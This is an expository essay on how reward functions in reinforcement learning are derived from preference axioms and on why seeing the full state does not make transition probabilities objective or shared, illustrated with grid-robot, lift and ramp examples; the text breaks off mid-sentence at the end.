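# Objective probabilities and full observability in theories of what agents should prefer

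## What do probability, preference and observability mean in a model of an agent?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what its actions will lead to. Reinforcement learning is the part of artificial intelligence in which a machine learns to act from a numerical signal, the reward. A family of theorems connects the two. If an agent's preferences meet certain consistency conditions, then there is a utility function, or a reward function, whose expected value ranks the agent's options exactly as the preferences do. Most of the theorems about reward treat the probabilities as given and assume that the agent can see the state of its environment. The second assumption does not justify the first, and a small example helps to show what each one means.

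*Markov Decision Process*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Waterloo, describes a robot on a grid of three rows and four columns. A wall fills the second square of the middle row. The last column has two exits, one worth −1 in the middle row and one worth +1 in the bottom row. The robot always knows which square it is on, but its moves are unreliable. In *Grid-world ad Russell*, a Czech Technical University exercise on the same kind of grid, the robot moves in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and at a right angle to it with probability 0.1 for each side. A robot that runs into a wall stays where it is.

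Suppose the robot stands on the third square of the middle row, with the wall on its left and the bad exit on its right. The good exit is two moves away, down and then right. The robot's designer has two plans in mind. The direct plan is to move down, then right, and to try again after every slip. The cautious plan is to drive left into the wall. A robot driving left can slip only up or down, so it never enters the bad exit, and sooner or later it slips down and can head for the good one. The cautious plan is slow, because the robot needs five moves on average to slip at all, and half of those slips take it up instead of down.

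The direct plan is quicker but riskier. If we ignore bumps that leave the robot in place, a robot heading down from the present square reaches the square below eight times in nine and falls into the bad exit one time in nine. From the square below, heading right, it reaches the good exit eight times in nine and slips back up one time in nine. If x is the chance that the direct plan reaches the good exit, then x = 8/9 × (8/9 + x/9), so x = 64/73, or about 0.88.

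To decide which plan the robot ought to prefer, the designer has to weigh a late arrival against a 12 per cent chance of the bad exit. This requires a measure of how much worse one outcome is than another, which the robot's perfect view of the grid does not provide.

### From lotteries to utility

A preference relation compares options in pairs. L ≽ M means that the agent finds L at least as good as M, L ≻ M that it finds L strictly better, and L ~ M that it is indifferent. A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for better options. Numbers that record only the order can't be used to compare gambles, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* shows. One pair of options has utilities 2 and 4, and another has 0 and 5. An even chance of either option averages 3 for the first pair and 2.5 for the second. Changing the 5 to 10 doesn't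 change the order of the four options, but it raises the second average to 5, above the first.

The solution is to include gambles among the options from the start. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, with the probabilities stated. On the grid, let A be a prompt arrival at the good exit, B a late arrival there, and C the bad exit. The designer prefers A to B and B to C. Suppose the designer can choose between B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C with probability 1 − p, and is indifferent when p = 0.7. If we set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, then u(B) = 0.7, because B is worth the same as the lottery, which is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.

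The direct plan is approximately a lottery with a 0.88 chance of A and a 0.12 chance of C. Its expected utility is 0.88, which is higher than the cautious plan's 0.7. If the floor is wet, so that a move succeeds only half the time and each sideways slip has probability 0.25, the same calculation gives the direct plan a 4/7 chance of A, about 0.57, and the cautious plan is better. The designer's preferences and the robot's ability to see are unchanged.

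The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. If A is +1 and C is −1, as in the grid, a late arrival (B) has a value of 0.4 instead of 0.7. On either scale, B is seven tenths of the way from C to A, and the measurement establishes only that proportion.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 under what conditions this way of reckoning is legitimate. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, restate their four axioms, which in substance are these, for all lotteries L, M and N:

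- Completeness: L ≽ M or M ≽ L.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Continuity: if L ≽ M ≽ N, then there is a p between 0 and 1, ends included, for which pL + (1 − p)N ~ M.
- Independence: for every p from 0 up to but not including 1, L ≽ M exactly when (1 − p)L + pN ≽ (1 − p)M + pN.

The expression pL + (1 − p)N stands for a compound lottery whose first draw leads to L with probability p and to N otherwise. According to the theorem, preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that L ≽ M exactly when the expected value of u under L is at least its expected value under M. Any other function with this property has the form au + b, with a > 0. Some papers, such as *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023), use strict preference instead and replace completeness and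 transitivity with asymmetry and negative transitivity. The two versions are equivalent.

The proof follows the interview with the designer. Continuity guarantees a point of indifference, such as the 0.7, and Independence allows an outcome inside a lottery to be swapped for its equivalent gamble. If a plan has an even chance of A or B, and B is as good as a 0.7 chance of A and a 0.3 chance of C, then the plan is as good as a 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85 chance of A, with C otherwise. Every lottery can be reduced in this way to a single chance of getting the best outcome rather than the worst, and the agent prefers the lottery with the larger chance. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.7 is justified only if they are the same sort of number and the agent accepts ordinary probability arithmetic on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the reduction of compound lotteries to simple ones by the laws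 of probability as a technical assumption of the theorem.

People object to the axioms. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend Independence by imagining a coin that has already landed out of sight. If it came up heads, the agent gets N whatever it chooses. If it came up tails, the agent gets L or M, so it may as well choose as if between L and M. Maurice Allais produced the standard counterexample in 1953. Many people would take $2,400 for certain over a hundred-ticket lottery in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. But if those 66 tickets pay nothing in both options, many of the same people prefer 33 tickets at $2,500 to 34 tickets at $2,400. Independence implies that this change should not affect their choice, because the 66 tickets pay the same in both options. Everyone in this example knows and accepts every probability, so the dispute is about how to weigh risk,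 and agreement about where probabilities come from would not settle it.

Continuity fails for anyone who holds that some outcome is infinitely bad. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) study an outcome so unsafe that any lottery with a positive chance of it is worse than every safe lottery. If the bad exit were a stairwell with people below, the designer might take this view, and then no p would make the gamble exactly as good as a late arrival. The designer would need two numbers for each outcome, and would compare plans first by their chance of disaster, using ordinary utility only to break ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that few people live like that, since they will cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill despite the small risk of being killed. The rule is also awkward for a robot on a slippery floor, because most plans differ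 at least slightly in their chance of disaster, so ordinary utility would rarely affect the choice.

More important here is where the 0.7 came from. The interviewer stated it, and the designer answered with a preference. From such answers one can work out utilities and nothing else. If the designer privately suspects that the draw is crooked and that an advertised 0.7 is really 0.6, then B is worth 0.6 to the designer, and the interviewer writes down 0.7 all the same. (Leonard Savage's theorem of 1954, which yields probabilities along with utilities, starts from preferences of another kind.)

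Accounts differ on what this restriction means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the theorem covers only options that come with an objective probability distribution. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, agrees that von Neumann and Morgenstern take probabilities for granted, but holds that their theorem fits any interpretation of probability, including personal belief, as long as the probabilities are given. Thoma is right about the mathematics, since the substitution above works wherever the 0.7 comes from. The encyclopedia's narrower reading is closer to practice when several parties use the theorem together, because a designer, a customer and a machine can combine their conclusions only if they use the same probabilities.

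### The Markov decision process

The usual model for the robot's series of moves is the Markov decision process. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) first defines the environment as a set of states S, a set of actions A, a distribution for the first state, and a transition function T. For each state s and action a, T(s, a) is a lottery over next states. The process is "Markov" because the chances of what comes next depend only on the present state and action. Pitis then completes the model with a reward R(s, a) for each state and action, and a discount factor γ of at least 0 and less than 1.

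A policy is a rule that says which action to take, or with what probability, in each situation. The direct plan and the cautious plan are both policies. A trajectory is one sequence of states and actions that actually occurs, for example when the robot heads down, bumps into the wall, heads down again and gets away. The value of a policy is the expected sum of its rewards, where a reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ to the power t. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 five steps from now is worth about 0.59 today, so the cautious robot's delay lowers the value of its plan.

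Textbook exercises specify the reward, such as the +1 and −1 on the grid, whereas the theorems derive it from preferences. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites a result of Bowling and colleagues that a Markov reward function can capture a preference relation if and only if the relation satisfies the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and a fifth one. Authors differ on what the preferences are over. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use lotteries over trajectories, and Pitis uses prospects, each of which is a starting state together with a policy.

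The model uses probability in several places. The 0.8 in the transition function describes how the wheels behave on the floor. The 0.7 in the interview is unrelated to the wheels or the floor, and any randomising device could have supplied it. The designer can therefore settle on u(B) = 0.7 without knowing how slippery the floor is, and needs that information only to pick a plan. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note in a footnote that, for their utility theorem, the transition probabilities matter only in determining which trajectories are possible. Shakerinava and colleagues count this separation of utilities from transition probabilities as an advantage of expected utility, especially where the environment is complex or unknown.

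The robot's own actions may also be random, since a policy can assign probabilities to them. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) calls this randomness choice and the environment's randomness chance, and applies Independence only to chance. Pitis's reason is that an agent making a choice can still change its mind, whereas an agent facing an imposed lottery cannot. Under his further axioms, a lottery between two equally good actions of value q is worth q, but the freedom to choose between them is worth q + (log 2)/β, where a higher β means a policy that favours better actions more sharply. Pitis concedes that one of the axioms behind this bonus is a strong assumption. He considers it a design decision whether a robot should value its own freedom to choose. If the designer decides it should not, the result is ordinary expected utility.

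Full observability means that the agent sees the current state at every step. The Waterloo notes list it separately from the unreliability of the moves. The robot knows where it is, but its actions do not always have their intended effect. The definition doesn't specify whether the robot knows the 0.8 probability.

Under partial observability, the agent receives signals that may leave the state uncertain. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a robot that can tell a corridor from an open room or a T-junction, but sometimes gets even that wrong. A partially observable Markov decision process has the same states, actions and transitions, plus a set of observations and their probabilities. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the example of an online shop that sees what is in a customer's basket but not the customer's age. Since the state is hidden, the agent must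 rely on its record of past actions and observations.

Suppose the robot in the grid has only one sensor, which reports whether there is a wall or an edge directly to its left. The reading is the same on the robot's present square as on all three squares of the left-hand column, so the robot can't tell these squares apart from the reading alone. Heading right leads to the good exit from the bottom-left corner, but straight into the bad one from the present square.

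### Kinds of probability and kinds of preference

An objective probability is one that everybody concerned treats as given and the same for all. It may be a physical chance, like the decay rate of an atom, or a long-run frequency, as when an engineer drives a real robot for a thousand moves, counts eight hundred good ones and writes down 0.8. It may also be a stipulation, like the 0.8 in the exercise, which was chosen by whoever set the problem. A subjective probability is a particular agent's degree of belief, which another rational agent may not share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mountaineer with good weather statistics for her region. The statistics don't determine the probability of a storm on the day of her climb, because she still has to judge how well they were collected and whether they apply to that day.

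Thoma notes that decision theorists sometimes speak of risk when objective probabilities are known, uncertainty when the agent can form its own judgement of them, ignorance when it cannot, and ambiguity when it can do so for some states but not others. A probability of 0.8 in a transition table may be a frequency, a guess or a convention, and the direct plan's chances are calculated the same way in each case.

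"Preference" also has more than one meaning. Many economists work with revealed preference: an agent prefers L to M if it actually chose L when M was available. Completeness then follows almost automatically, because an agent that must choose always chooses something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains choices. Thoma gives two reasons why they are uncomfortable with the economists' usage. If a preference is nothing but a choice, it cannot explain that choice, and nobody could ever choose against their own preference.

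A different pair of terms is more useful for theorems about reward. A normative preference is one that an agent ought to have under stated axioms, whether or not any choice reveals it. A preference is expressible if the agent or a person could face a choice that would reveal it. The designer's preference between the direct and the cautious plan, with the robot on its present square, is expressible because we can ask the designer or watch which program the designer installs. But the robot never faces a choice between following the direct plan from this square and following the cautious plan from the top-left corner, because it does not get to pick where it stands. Pitis, whose 2019 theorem relies on such comparisons, grants that within the model "an agent only ever chooses between prospects originating in the same state", and offers the comparisons for normative purposes.

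Three questions are separate: whether the agent sees the state, whether everyone who applies the model shares its probabilities, and whether choices could reveal the preferences in the model. If a designer and a safety inspector both know the robot's square at every moment, the designer may still put the probability of each sideways slip at 0.1 and the inspector at 0.25, and so they may recommend different plans even with the same utilities. If the robot's camera is covered but both accept the same published figures for slips and sensor errors, they share probabilities about a state that neither can see. Even if the camera is uncovered and they keep the agreed figures, the robot never chooses its starting square, so its choices cannot reveal a preference for one starting square over another.

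## Where do probabilities enter the derivation of a reward function?

To derive a reward function, a theorist starts from an agent's preferences between whole futures and works back to a number for each step. Pitis did this in 2019 with a proof that uses probabilities from two sources. The theorist chooses the odds of the lotteries that the agent compares, but the transition probabilities T(s, a) describe an environment, so somebody has to know or assume them. In other theorems, almost the same formula follows from the lottery odds alone, and the transition probabilities are needed only to rank policies.

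### Prospects and the seven axioms

Pitis derives the reward from preferences, so he first needs to decide what the preferences compare. He rejects policies on their own because an agent's preference between two policies can depend on where the agent is. If the environment has two regions with no route between them, the agent could prefer one policy in the first region and the other in the second, so neither policy would be preferred overall. He also rejects trajectories, because a trajectory includes only what happened and not what could have happened.

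A prospect (s, Π) includes the starting state, which solves the problem with policies. However, s and Π determine the random future only once the transition probabilities T are fixed. For example, an agent that starts on the same square and runs the same program faces a different random future on a wet floor than on a dry one. The derivation therefore depends on transition probabilities from the start, although the notation (s, Π) doesn't show them.

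Even with the starting state fixed, an agent's preferences might depend on its past. A courier who has already climbed the stairs twice may want the lift the third time. Pitis excludes this by assuming Markov preference, which means that preferences between prospects do not depend on the time or on the history. He argues that a theorist may choose to consider only the first moment, that the usual objective of a Markov decision process already implies the assumption, and that typical learning agents, such as the Atari-playing program DQN, already work under this restriction.

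When history does matter, the designer can include it in the state. To do this, the designer groups together all histories that end in the same state and leave the agent with the same preferences over what to do next, then treats each group as a new state. Each new state takes its transition probabilities from the original state in which its histories end, so the regrouping doesn't change the probabilities. The drawback is that there may be uncountably many new states, even when there are few original ones.

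The first four of the seven axioms are those of von Neumann and Morgenstern, applied to lotteries over prospects. A lottery might give the grid robot a 0.7 chance of starting in the top-left corner with the cautious plan and a 0.3 chance of starting beside the bad exit with the direct plan. These probabilities are stipulated, like the odds in the designer's interview. No robot on the grid faces such a choice. Pitis instead imagines an agent choosing from behind a veil of ignorance, before it knows where it will start. The axioms yield a utility U(s, Π) for every prospect.

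The other three axioms concern action over time. Here aΠ is the policy of taking action a first and then following Π.

- Irrelevance of unrealizable actions: if Π and Ω generate the same random process from s, the agent is indifferent between (s, Π) and (s, Ω).
- Dynamic consistency: (s, aΠ) ≻ (s, aΩ) if and only if (T(s, a), Π) ≻ (T(s, a), Ω).
- Horizon continuity: if the agent follows Π for n steps and Ω afterwards, the utility of doing so approaches U(s, Π) as n grows.

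The axiom on unrealizable actions applies, for example, to two programs that differ only on squares the robot can never reach. Pitis (2023) defines a prospect as the random process itself, so the axiom holds by definition. Either way, T determines which squares the robot can't reach.

### A consistent plan at one probability and an inconsistent one at another

T appears explicitly in the statement of dynamic consistency. Suppose a delivery robot can take an unreliable lift (action a), which stops at the first floor (s1) with probability p and otherwise at the second (s2). Program Π has a utility of 10 on the first floor and 0 on the second, while program Ω has a utility of 4 on the first and 20 on the second. Before the doors open, Π has an expected utility of 10p and Ω has an expected utility of 4p + 20(1 − p) = 20 − 16p.

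If p = 0.8, Π is worth 8 and Ω is worth 7.2, so an agent that satisfies the axiom must prefer riding and running Π to riding and running Ω while it is still waiting for the lift. If p = 0.7, Π is worth 7 and Ω is worth 8.8, and the axiom requires the opposite preference. The required preference switches at p = 10/13, or about 0.77. An observer who knows the four utilities and hears that the robot would rather ride and run Π can't tell whether this is consistent with the axiom without knowing p, because the axiom constrains preferences only relative to a stated T.

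It also doesn't cover what happens once the doors open. If p = 0.8 and the lift stops at the second floor, the robot would rather run Ω, although it had ranked Π higher. Pitis counts this as consistent because his axiom compares preferences before and after the agent chooses an action, not before and after it learns the result. A stricter axiom would be impossible to satisfy here, because whichever program the robot ranked higher in advance, the other is better on some floor.

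### From the axioms to a reward

The resulting theorem has the form of a Bellman equation, the recursive formula on which most of reinforcement learning depends. There are functions R and Γ, with Γ always positive, such that for every state s, action a and policy Π

U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) E[U(s′, Π)],

where E is the average over next states s′ drawn from T(s, a). R is a reward, and Γ is a discount factor that may vary with the state and the action.

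For the proof, fix s and a and let Π range over all policies. Each Π has two scores. The first is U(s, aΠ), its utility before the agent takes action a, and the second is the average of U(s′, Π) over the next states s′, weighted by T(s, a). By dynamic consistency, both scores put the policies in the same order. This is not enough, because two scores can give the same order without one being an affine function of the other, as with positive numbers and their squares.

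Pitis closes the gap by letting policies be random. The agent can toss a coin and follow Π on heads and Ω on tails. On each score, the mixed policy gets the average of what Π and Ω get. Both scores are therefore expected-utility functions for the same preferences, and such a function is unique apart from its zero and its unit. So the first score equals the second multiplied by a positive number, Γ(s, a), plus a constant, R(s, a). This argument does not use horizon continuity.

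The randomness in the proof comes from the agent. Pitis's 2026 paper limits Independence to chance, so its expected-utility axioms and dynamic consistency establish the Bellman relation only where the continuation is deterministic. Further axioms determine the value of a random policy.

The lift example shows how much R and Γ depend on T. Suppose the designer values riding and then running Π at 5, and riding and then running Ω at 4.6. With p = 0.8, the next-state averages are 8 and 7.2. The two values differ by 0.8 after the ride and by 0.4 before it, so Γ = 0.5 and R = 5 − 0.5 × 8 = 1. Given these same utilities, an analyst who believes that p = 0.9 gets averages of 9 and 5.6, so Γ = 0.12 and R = 3.94. An analyst who believes that p = 0.7 gets a negative Γ, which the theorem rules out, and concludes that the designer is inconsistent, even though the designer's preferences haven't changed.

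A robot that can see which floor it is on doesn't have to commit itself to one program. It can run Π on the first floor and Ω on the second, which is worth 10p + 20(1 − p) on arrival and beats either program alone whenever p is strictly between 0 and 1. So p makes no difference to what the robot should do after the ride, only to whether it should ride. With R = 1 and Γ = 0.5, riding is worth 1 + 0.5 × 12 = 7 if p = 0.8, and 7.5 if p = 0.7. If taking the stairs is worth 7.25, the robot should take the stairs in the first case and the lift in the second. (This supposes that R and Γ stay the same when p changes. The axioms apply to one environment at a time, so they don't guarantee it.)

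Reinforcement learning traditionally uses one fixed discount factor γ, not a variable Γ. Pitis proves that for any γ in [0, 1), exactly one reward function R′ keeps the agent's best policy optimal and its value unchanged. It is R′(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γE[U*(s′)], where U* is the utility of acting optimally from then on. This reward depends on the transition probabilities. With γ = 0.9, the reward for taking the lift is 7 − 0.9 × 12 = −3.8 if p = 0.8, and 7.5 − 0.9 × 13 = −4.2 if p = 0.7. A designer who programs −3.8 into the robot has therefore also programmed in the estimate p = 0.8. If a mechanic repairs the lift, p changes and the reward is out of date, although nobody's preferences have changed. Pitis also points out that R′ may rank policies other than the best one in the wrong order.

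His example of why a fixed discount is too narrow involves no chance. An agent can walk along a cliff forever on a low, middle or high path, worth 100, 0 and 50 respectively. It can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb. Jumping from the middle path at once is worth 80, and jumping after one more step is worth 70. From the high path, jumping down twice in a row is worth 70, and doing so after one more step is worth 60. With a fixed γ, the reward for a step along the middle path must be 70 − 80γ, and the reward for a step along the high path must be 60 − 70γ, which is smaller by 10(1 − γ). Walking the middle path forever would then be worth more than walking the high path forever, which contradicts the values of 0 and 50. A variable discount removes the conflict, for example with R = 25 and Γ = 0.5 for a step along the high path, and R = 0 and Γ = 0.875 for a step along the middle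 path.

Γ can be greater than 1, and then the transition probabilities determine whether the utilities exist. Pitis changes the example so that an agent on the high path trips half the time and slides down to the middle path, and he sets Γ to 1.2 for a step along the high path. If an agent tries to stay on the high path and jumps to the low one once it has slid down, its utility satisfies U = 25 + 1.2(0.5U + 0.5 × 80), so U = 182.5. If the agent tripped on only one step in ten, each further step would multiply the expected weight on later rewards by 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, and the expected total would grow without limit. The same R and Γ satisfy horizon continuity only if the agent trips more than one time in six.

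### Utilities that do not depend on the lift

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh treat finite trajectories as the outcomes and let the agent compare lotteries over them. They add one axiom, memorylessness, to the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Memorylessness means that if τ is a trajectory that ends in state s, and L and M are lotteries over what comes next, then τ followed by L is at least as good as τ followed by M exactly when L is at least as good as M.

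Their proof has the same core as the one above. Putting a transition t in front of every continuation leaves the order of all lotteries unchanged, so the utilities before and after must lie on a straight line:

u(t · τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ).

Here t · τ is the transition t followed by the trajectory τ, the empty trajectory has utility 0, and m(t) is a positive multiplier. A transition is a triple (s, a, s′), so it already includes the state the agent reached. The formula does not average over next states or contain T.

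For the lift, the designer now assigns utilities to four completed rides: 10 for the first floor and 0 for the second with Π, and 4 and 20 for the same floors with Ω. These utilities stay the same when the mechanic repairs the lift. The designer needs p to rank policies, because Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh define a policy's value as the expected utility of the trajectories it generates. Before that, the designer needs to know only which rides are possible. If it turns out that the lift can also stop in the basement, the designer has more rides to evaluate, but the original four utilities don't change.

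This theorem still requires lotteries with exact odds. To get the ordinary sum of rewards, in which every multiplier m(t) is 1, it replaces memorylessness with a stronger axiom, additivity. The proof starts with a fair coin flip between some trajectory τ and the empty trajectory. By additivity, the agent is indifferent between adding a transition t in front of τ and adding it in front of the empty trajectory, as long as each has probability one half. In utilities, ½(r(t) + m(t)u(τ)) = ½r(t) + ½u(τ), so m(t) = 1 whenever u(τ) isn't zero.

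Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, remove the environment more thoroughly. They examine Richard Sutton's claim that all goals can be thought of as maximising expected cumulative reward. They define a goal as a preference relation over probability distributions of finite histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. They note that goals in this sense "make no reference to the environment", whose role is to limit which histories are possible.

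Their additional axiom, temporal γ-indifference, uses a weighted coin to express how much a delay matters. For a transition t with discount γ, and any two distributions A and B, the agent must be indifferent between these gambles:

- t followed by A with probability 1/(1 + γ), and B otherwise;
- t followed by B with probability 1/(1 + γ), and A otherwise.

When γ = 1, the coin is fair, and the agent is indifferent to which of the two futures t postpones. When γ = 0.9, the coin must land heads with probability 10/19. If A is a single history h and B is the empty history, setting the expected utilities of the two gambles equal gives u(t · h) = r(t) + γu(h). Bowling and colleagues restrict γ to values from 0 to 1. They also show that their axiom is equivalent to the earlier additivity axiom if γ = 1 for every transition, and to the earlier memorylessness axiom if γ can be any non-negative number.

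A small error in the coin's assumed probability can greatly change the value of a stream of rewards. If the agent is indifferent when the coin comes up heads with probability w, then γ = (1 − w)/w. Suppose the theorist believes that w = 10/19, but the coin is fair and the agent knows it. The theorist then derives a discount factor of 0.9 for an agent that doesn't discount. The theorist's probability is off by less than three percentage points, yet a reward of 1 at every step, forever, is worth 10 with a discount factor of 0.9 and has no finite value without discounting.

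Bowling and colleagues also describe a procedure for constructing the reward from preferences. It sorts all single transitions, and every transition repeated once, from worst to best. For each one, it then searches for the coin weight that makes a gamble between the best and the worst equally good. The only input is the preference relation, and the running time depends on the number of actions and observations. A designer could carry out the procedure before anyone had built the environment, provided that the designer trusted the coin to land with its stated probabilities.

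The environment's probabilities enter the derivation at the step from histories to policies. For each length n, a policy and an environment produce a distribution over histories of that length. The probability of a history is the product of the environment's probabilities for the observations and the policy's probabilities for the actions. One policy is at least as good as another if its distribution is at least as good at every length from some point onwards. As *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) points out, the comparison may switch back and forth over many lengths before it settles.

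This link from histories to policies is a separate assumption, and it rules out some goals. Bowling and colleagues take an example from earlier work by Abel and others, in which somebody prefers one of two policies that differ only in a state neither policy ever reaches. Both policies produce the same histories, so no reward can favour either, and Bowling and colleagues reject the preference. In a different environment, the state might be reachable and the preference legitimate.

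### Newer axioms with the same lotteries

Two papers from 2025 change other parts of the framework, but the agent still compares distributions whose probabilities are given. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) defines preferences over arbitrary probability distributions of trajectories that share a distribution of starting states. It uses these distributions instead of policies because some of them match no Markov policy. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) applies the four classical axioms and temporal γ-indifference to distributions of returns (discounted sums of rewards).

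Shakerinava and colleagues make the most radical change by removing Continuity. Their pairs of numbers rank plans first by their chance of disaster. They keep Independence, so their derivation still uses a coin with a stated probability of heads. In their illustration, an agent has four steps, and leaving certain coloured states carries a 0.1 chance of disaster. From one of these states, the agent should give up a high reward and go left, because that is safer. From another, both directions are equally safe, so it should go right for the reward.

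The designer still needs the transition probabilities to compare policies, and the comparison is now much more sensitive to errors in them. With an ordinary utility function, misjudging a risk by 0.001 changes a plan's estimated value by a thousandth of the gap between the outcomes. With the pair, a plan with a 0.100 chance of disaster ranks above one with a 0.101 chance whatever else the two plans offer, so an error in the third decimal place can reverse their order.

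Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that a designer in a known, fixed environment may be able to use a simpler, scalar reward. Suppose the available plans differ in their chance of disaster by at least 0.01 or not at all, and in expected ordinary utility by at most 10. A single penalty of more than 1,000 for disaster then ranks them exactly as the pair does. But to choose the penalty, the designer has to know the minimum difference of 0.01, which comes from the transition probabilities. The pair works in any environment because it doesn't rely on such a figure.

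### What a trajectory leaves out

Trajectories allow the designer to leave out the transition probabilities, but Pitis gives a reason to start with prospects instead, which is that in a trajectory all the uncertainty has already been resolved. Suppose the grid robot moves down from its square beside the bad exit, then right, and reaches the good exit. The first move carries a 10 per cent risk of ending in the bad exit on the dry floor and a 25 per cent risk on the wet floor, but the trajectory is the same. Someone judging the result will rate both runs equally, while someone judging the decision will rate the run on the wet floor lower. When we ask people to compare trajectories, it is unclear which of these judgments we are asking for.

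A decision is harder to judge when the trajectory came close to a difficult region without entering it, because one would have to guess how the agent would have coped there. In 2023 Pitis added that people often do consider what could have happened, so their preferences over trajectories are not guaranteed to satisfy Independence, or even asymmetry.

The objection is serious for anyone who defines utility over trajectories to keep it separate from the environment. If the person rates the same run lower when the floor is wet, the utility of a trajectory depends on the transition probabilities T. We could add the risk to the description of the outcome, so that "arrived after a 25 per cent risk" and "arrived after a 10 per cent risk" become two different outcomes. The axioms would then hold again, but the agent's preferences would be partly about the transition probabilities.

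Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh argue that finite trajectories are simpler to work with than pairs of states and policies, because finite trajectories form a countable set while the pairs form a large continuous one. By their count, they add one axiom to von Neumann and Morgenstern's four, while Pitis needs two axioms and an assumption for the equivalent result.

Bowling and colleagues argue on principle that what an agent should do after a given history should not depend on other pasts that might have occurred but did not. This principle follows from Independence, and they find it much harder to reject than Independence itself. Some plausible goals still violate it. Suppose a delivery robot takes a lift that may stop at the first or second floor, and it must keep its average number of collisions below a limit. Even when the robot knows that the lift has stopped at the first floor, whether it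 may take a risky short cut there depends on how careful it would have been on the second.

The argument is convincing for decisions about what to do next, since the robot can no longer affect anything on the floor where it isn't. The case is different for a designer who rates finished runs to choose between programs, because one lucky run is poor evidence for a program. The designer can safely rate runs purely by their results if there are enough runs for luck to even out, or if the designer knows T and can weight each trajectory by its probability. With only a few runs and an unknown floor, the designer has good reason to consider the risks as well.

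The theories differ more in their starting points than in their formulas. Pitis accepts that once R and Γ are available, trajectories can be ranked by their total discounted reward. The main difference in the formulas is that he allows a discount factor above 1. The economists Meyer and Epstein had used bounded utilities for arbitrary trajectories to prove that the factor can never exceed 1. Their argument requires a utility for the trajectory that repeats one state and action forever. Pitis replies that such a trajectory may be impossible, like a chess game in which every move is e4, and that an agent needs no preference about it. In his slippery cliff example, the walk that stays on the high path forever has probability zero and an infinite total discounted reward, while the plan of trying to stay there has a value of 182.5. If the agent never tripped, the plan could produce only that walk.

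## Does seeing the full state make the probabilities objective?

Three claims about an agent in a Markov decision process are distinct: that it sees the current state, that it knows the transition probabilities, and that these probabilities are objective, so that everyone who uses the model has to accept them. A theorem that ranks policies requires transition probabilities, and the usual definition of a Markov decision process supplies them along with a state that the agent can see. A reader may therefore conflate the three claims and conclude that an agent that sees everything must have the right probabilities, and that anyone else who looked would arrive at the same ones.

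An agent can see the state without knowing the probabilities, and it can know the probabilities without seeing the state.

| | Agent knows the transition probabilities | Agent does not know them |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent sees the state** | The grid exercise: the robot sees its square, and its program contains the 0.8 from the exercise. | A delivery robot at the foot of a ramp that no robot has tried. |
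| **State is partly hidden** | Blackjack from a freshly shuffled deck: one of the dealer's cards lies face down, but the player can work out the odds of every draw. | The same robot at the same ramp with its camera covered. |

The confusion is understandable because people often use the name "Markov decision process" for the top left cell alone. *Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Large Structured Domains* (2012) points out that computing an optimal policy in this framework requires full knowledge of the transition dynamics, and calls this "a strong assumption in practice".

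Two of the papers that derive rewards from preferences assume the transition probabilities and don't argue for them from observability. Pitis (2019) includes the transition probabilities, T, in the definition of the environment without saying why an agent should believe them, and opens by describing reinforcement learning as the study of agents in a "partially known environment". Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also make the transition probabilities part of their model. The abstract of *Rational Multi-Objective Agents Must Admit Non-Markov Reward Representations* (Pitis, Bailey and Ba, 2022) lists the paper's axioms as the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, dynamic consistency, and Pareto indifference (if every objective is indifferent between two options, so is the agent). It does not mention observability.

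### Two robots at the foot of a ramp

Suppose the delivery robot either gets up the ramp or rolls back to the bottom, and always sees which of the two happened. Its chance of success is either 0.9 or 0.1, depending on how well its tyres grip this kind of surface, and nobody has measured the grip. If the robot assigns probability q to the chance being 0.9, it predicts success with probability 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q).

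Robot A starts with even odds, so q = 0.5 and it predicts a 0.5 chance of success. After it sees one successful climb, Bayes' rule raises q to 0.45/0.5 = 0.9, the share of that predicted chance that came from the high value. Its next prediction is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Robot B starts with q = 0.2, perhaps because its manufacturer has mostly tested slippery ramps, and predicts success with probability 0.26. After the same success, its q rises to 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69, and its predicted probability of success rises to about 0.65.

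Both robots saw everything there was to see, including the same start and the same result, and both calculated correctly. They still differ by 17 percentage points because they started with different odds, so better cameras would not help.

### The unknown probability as a hidden state

The standard model for this situation is the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, which the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* credits to Duff in 2002. The agent starts with a prior distribution over the unknown transition probabilities and updates it after every move. As *Estimation and Control Using Sampling-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains, adding the unknown parameters to the state makes the problem partially observable. The robot sees its position but not the grip, so the grip acts as a hidden part of the state that never changes.

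*Reinforcement Learning* gives the equations for an agent that plans with the pair (s, b), where b is its belief about the parameter θ. The probability of the next state is an average over the belief:

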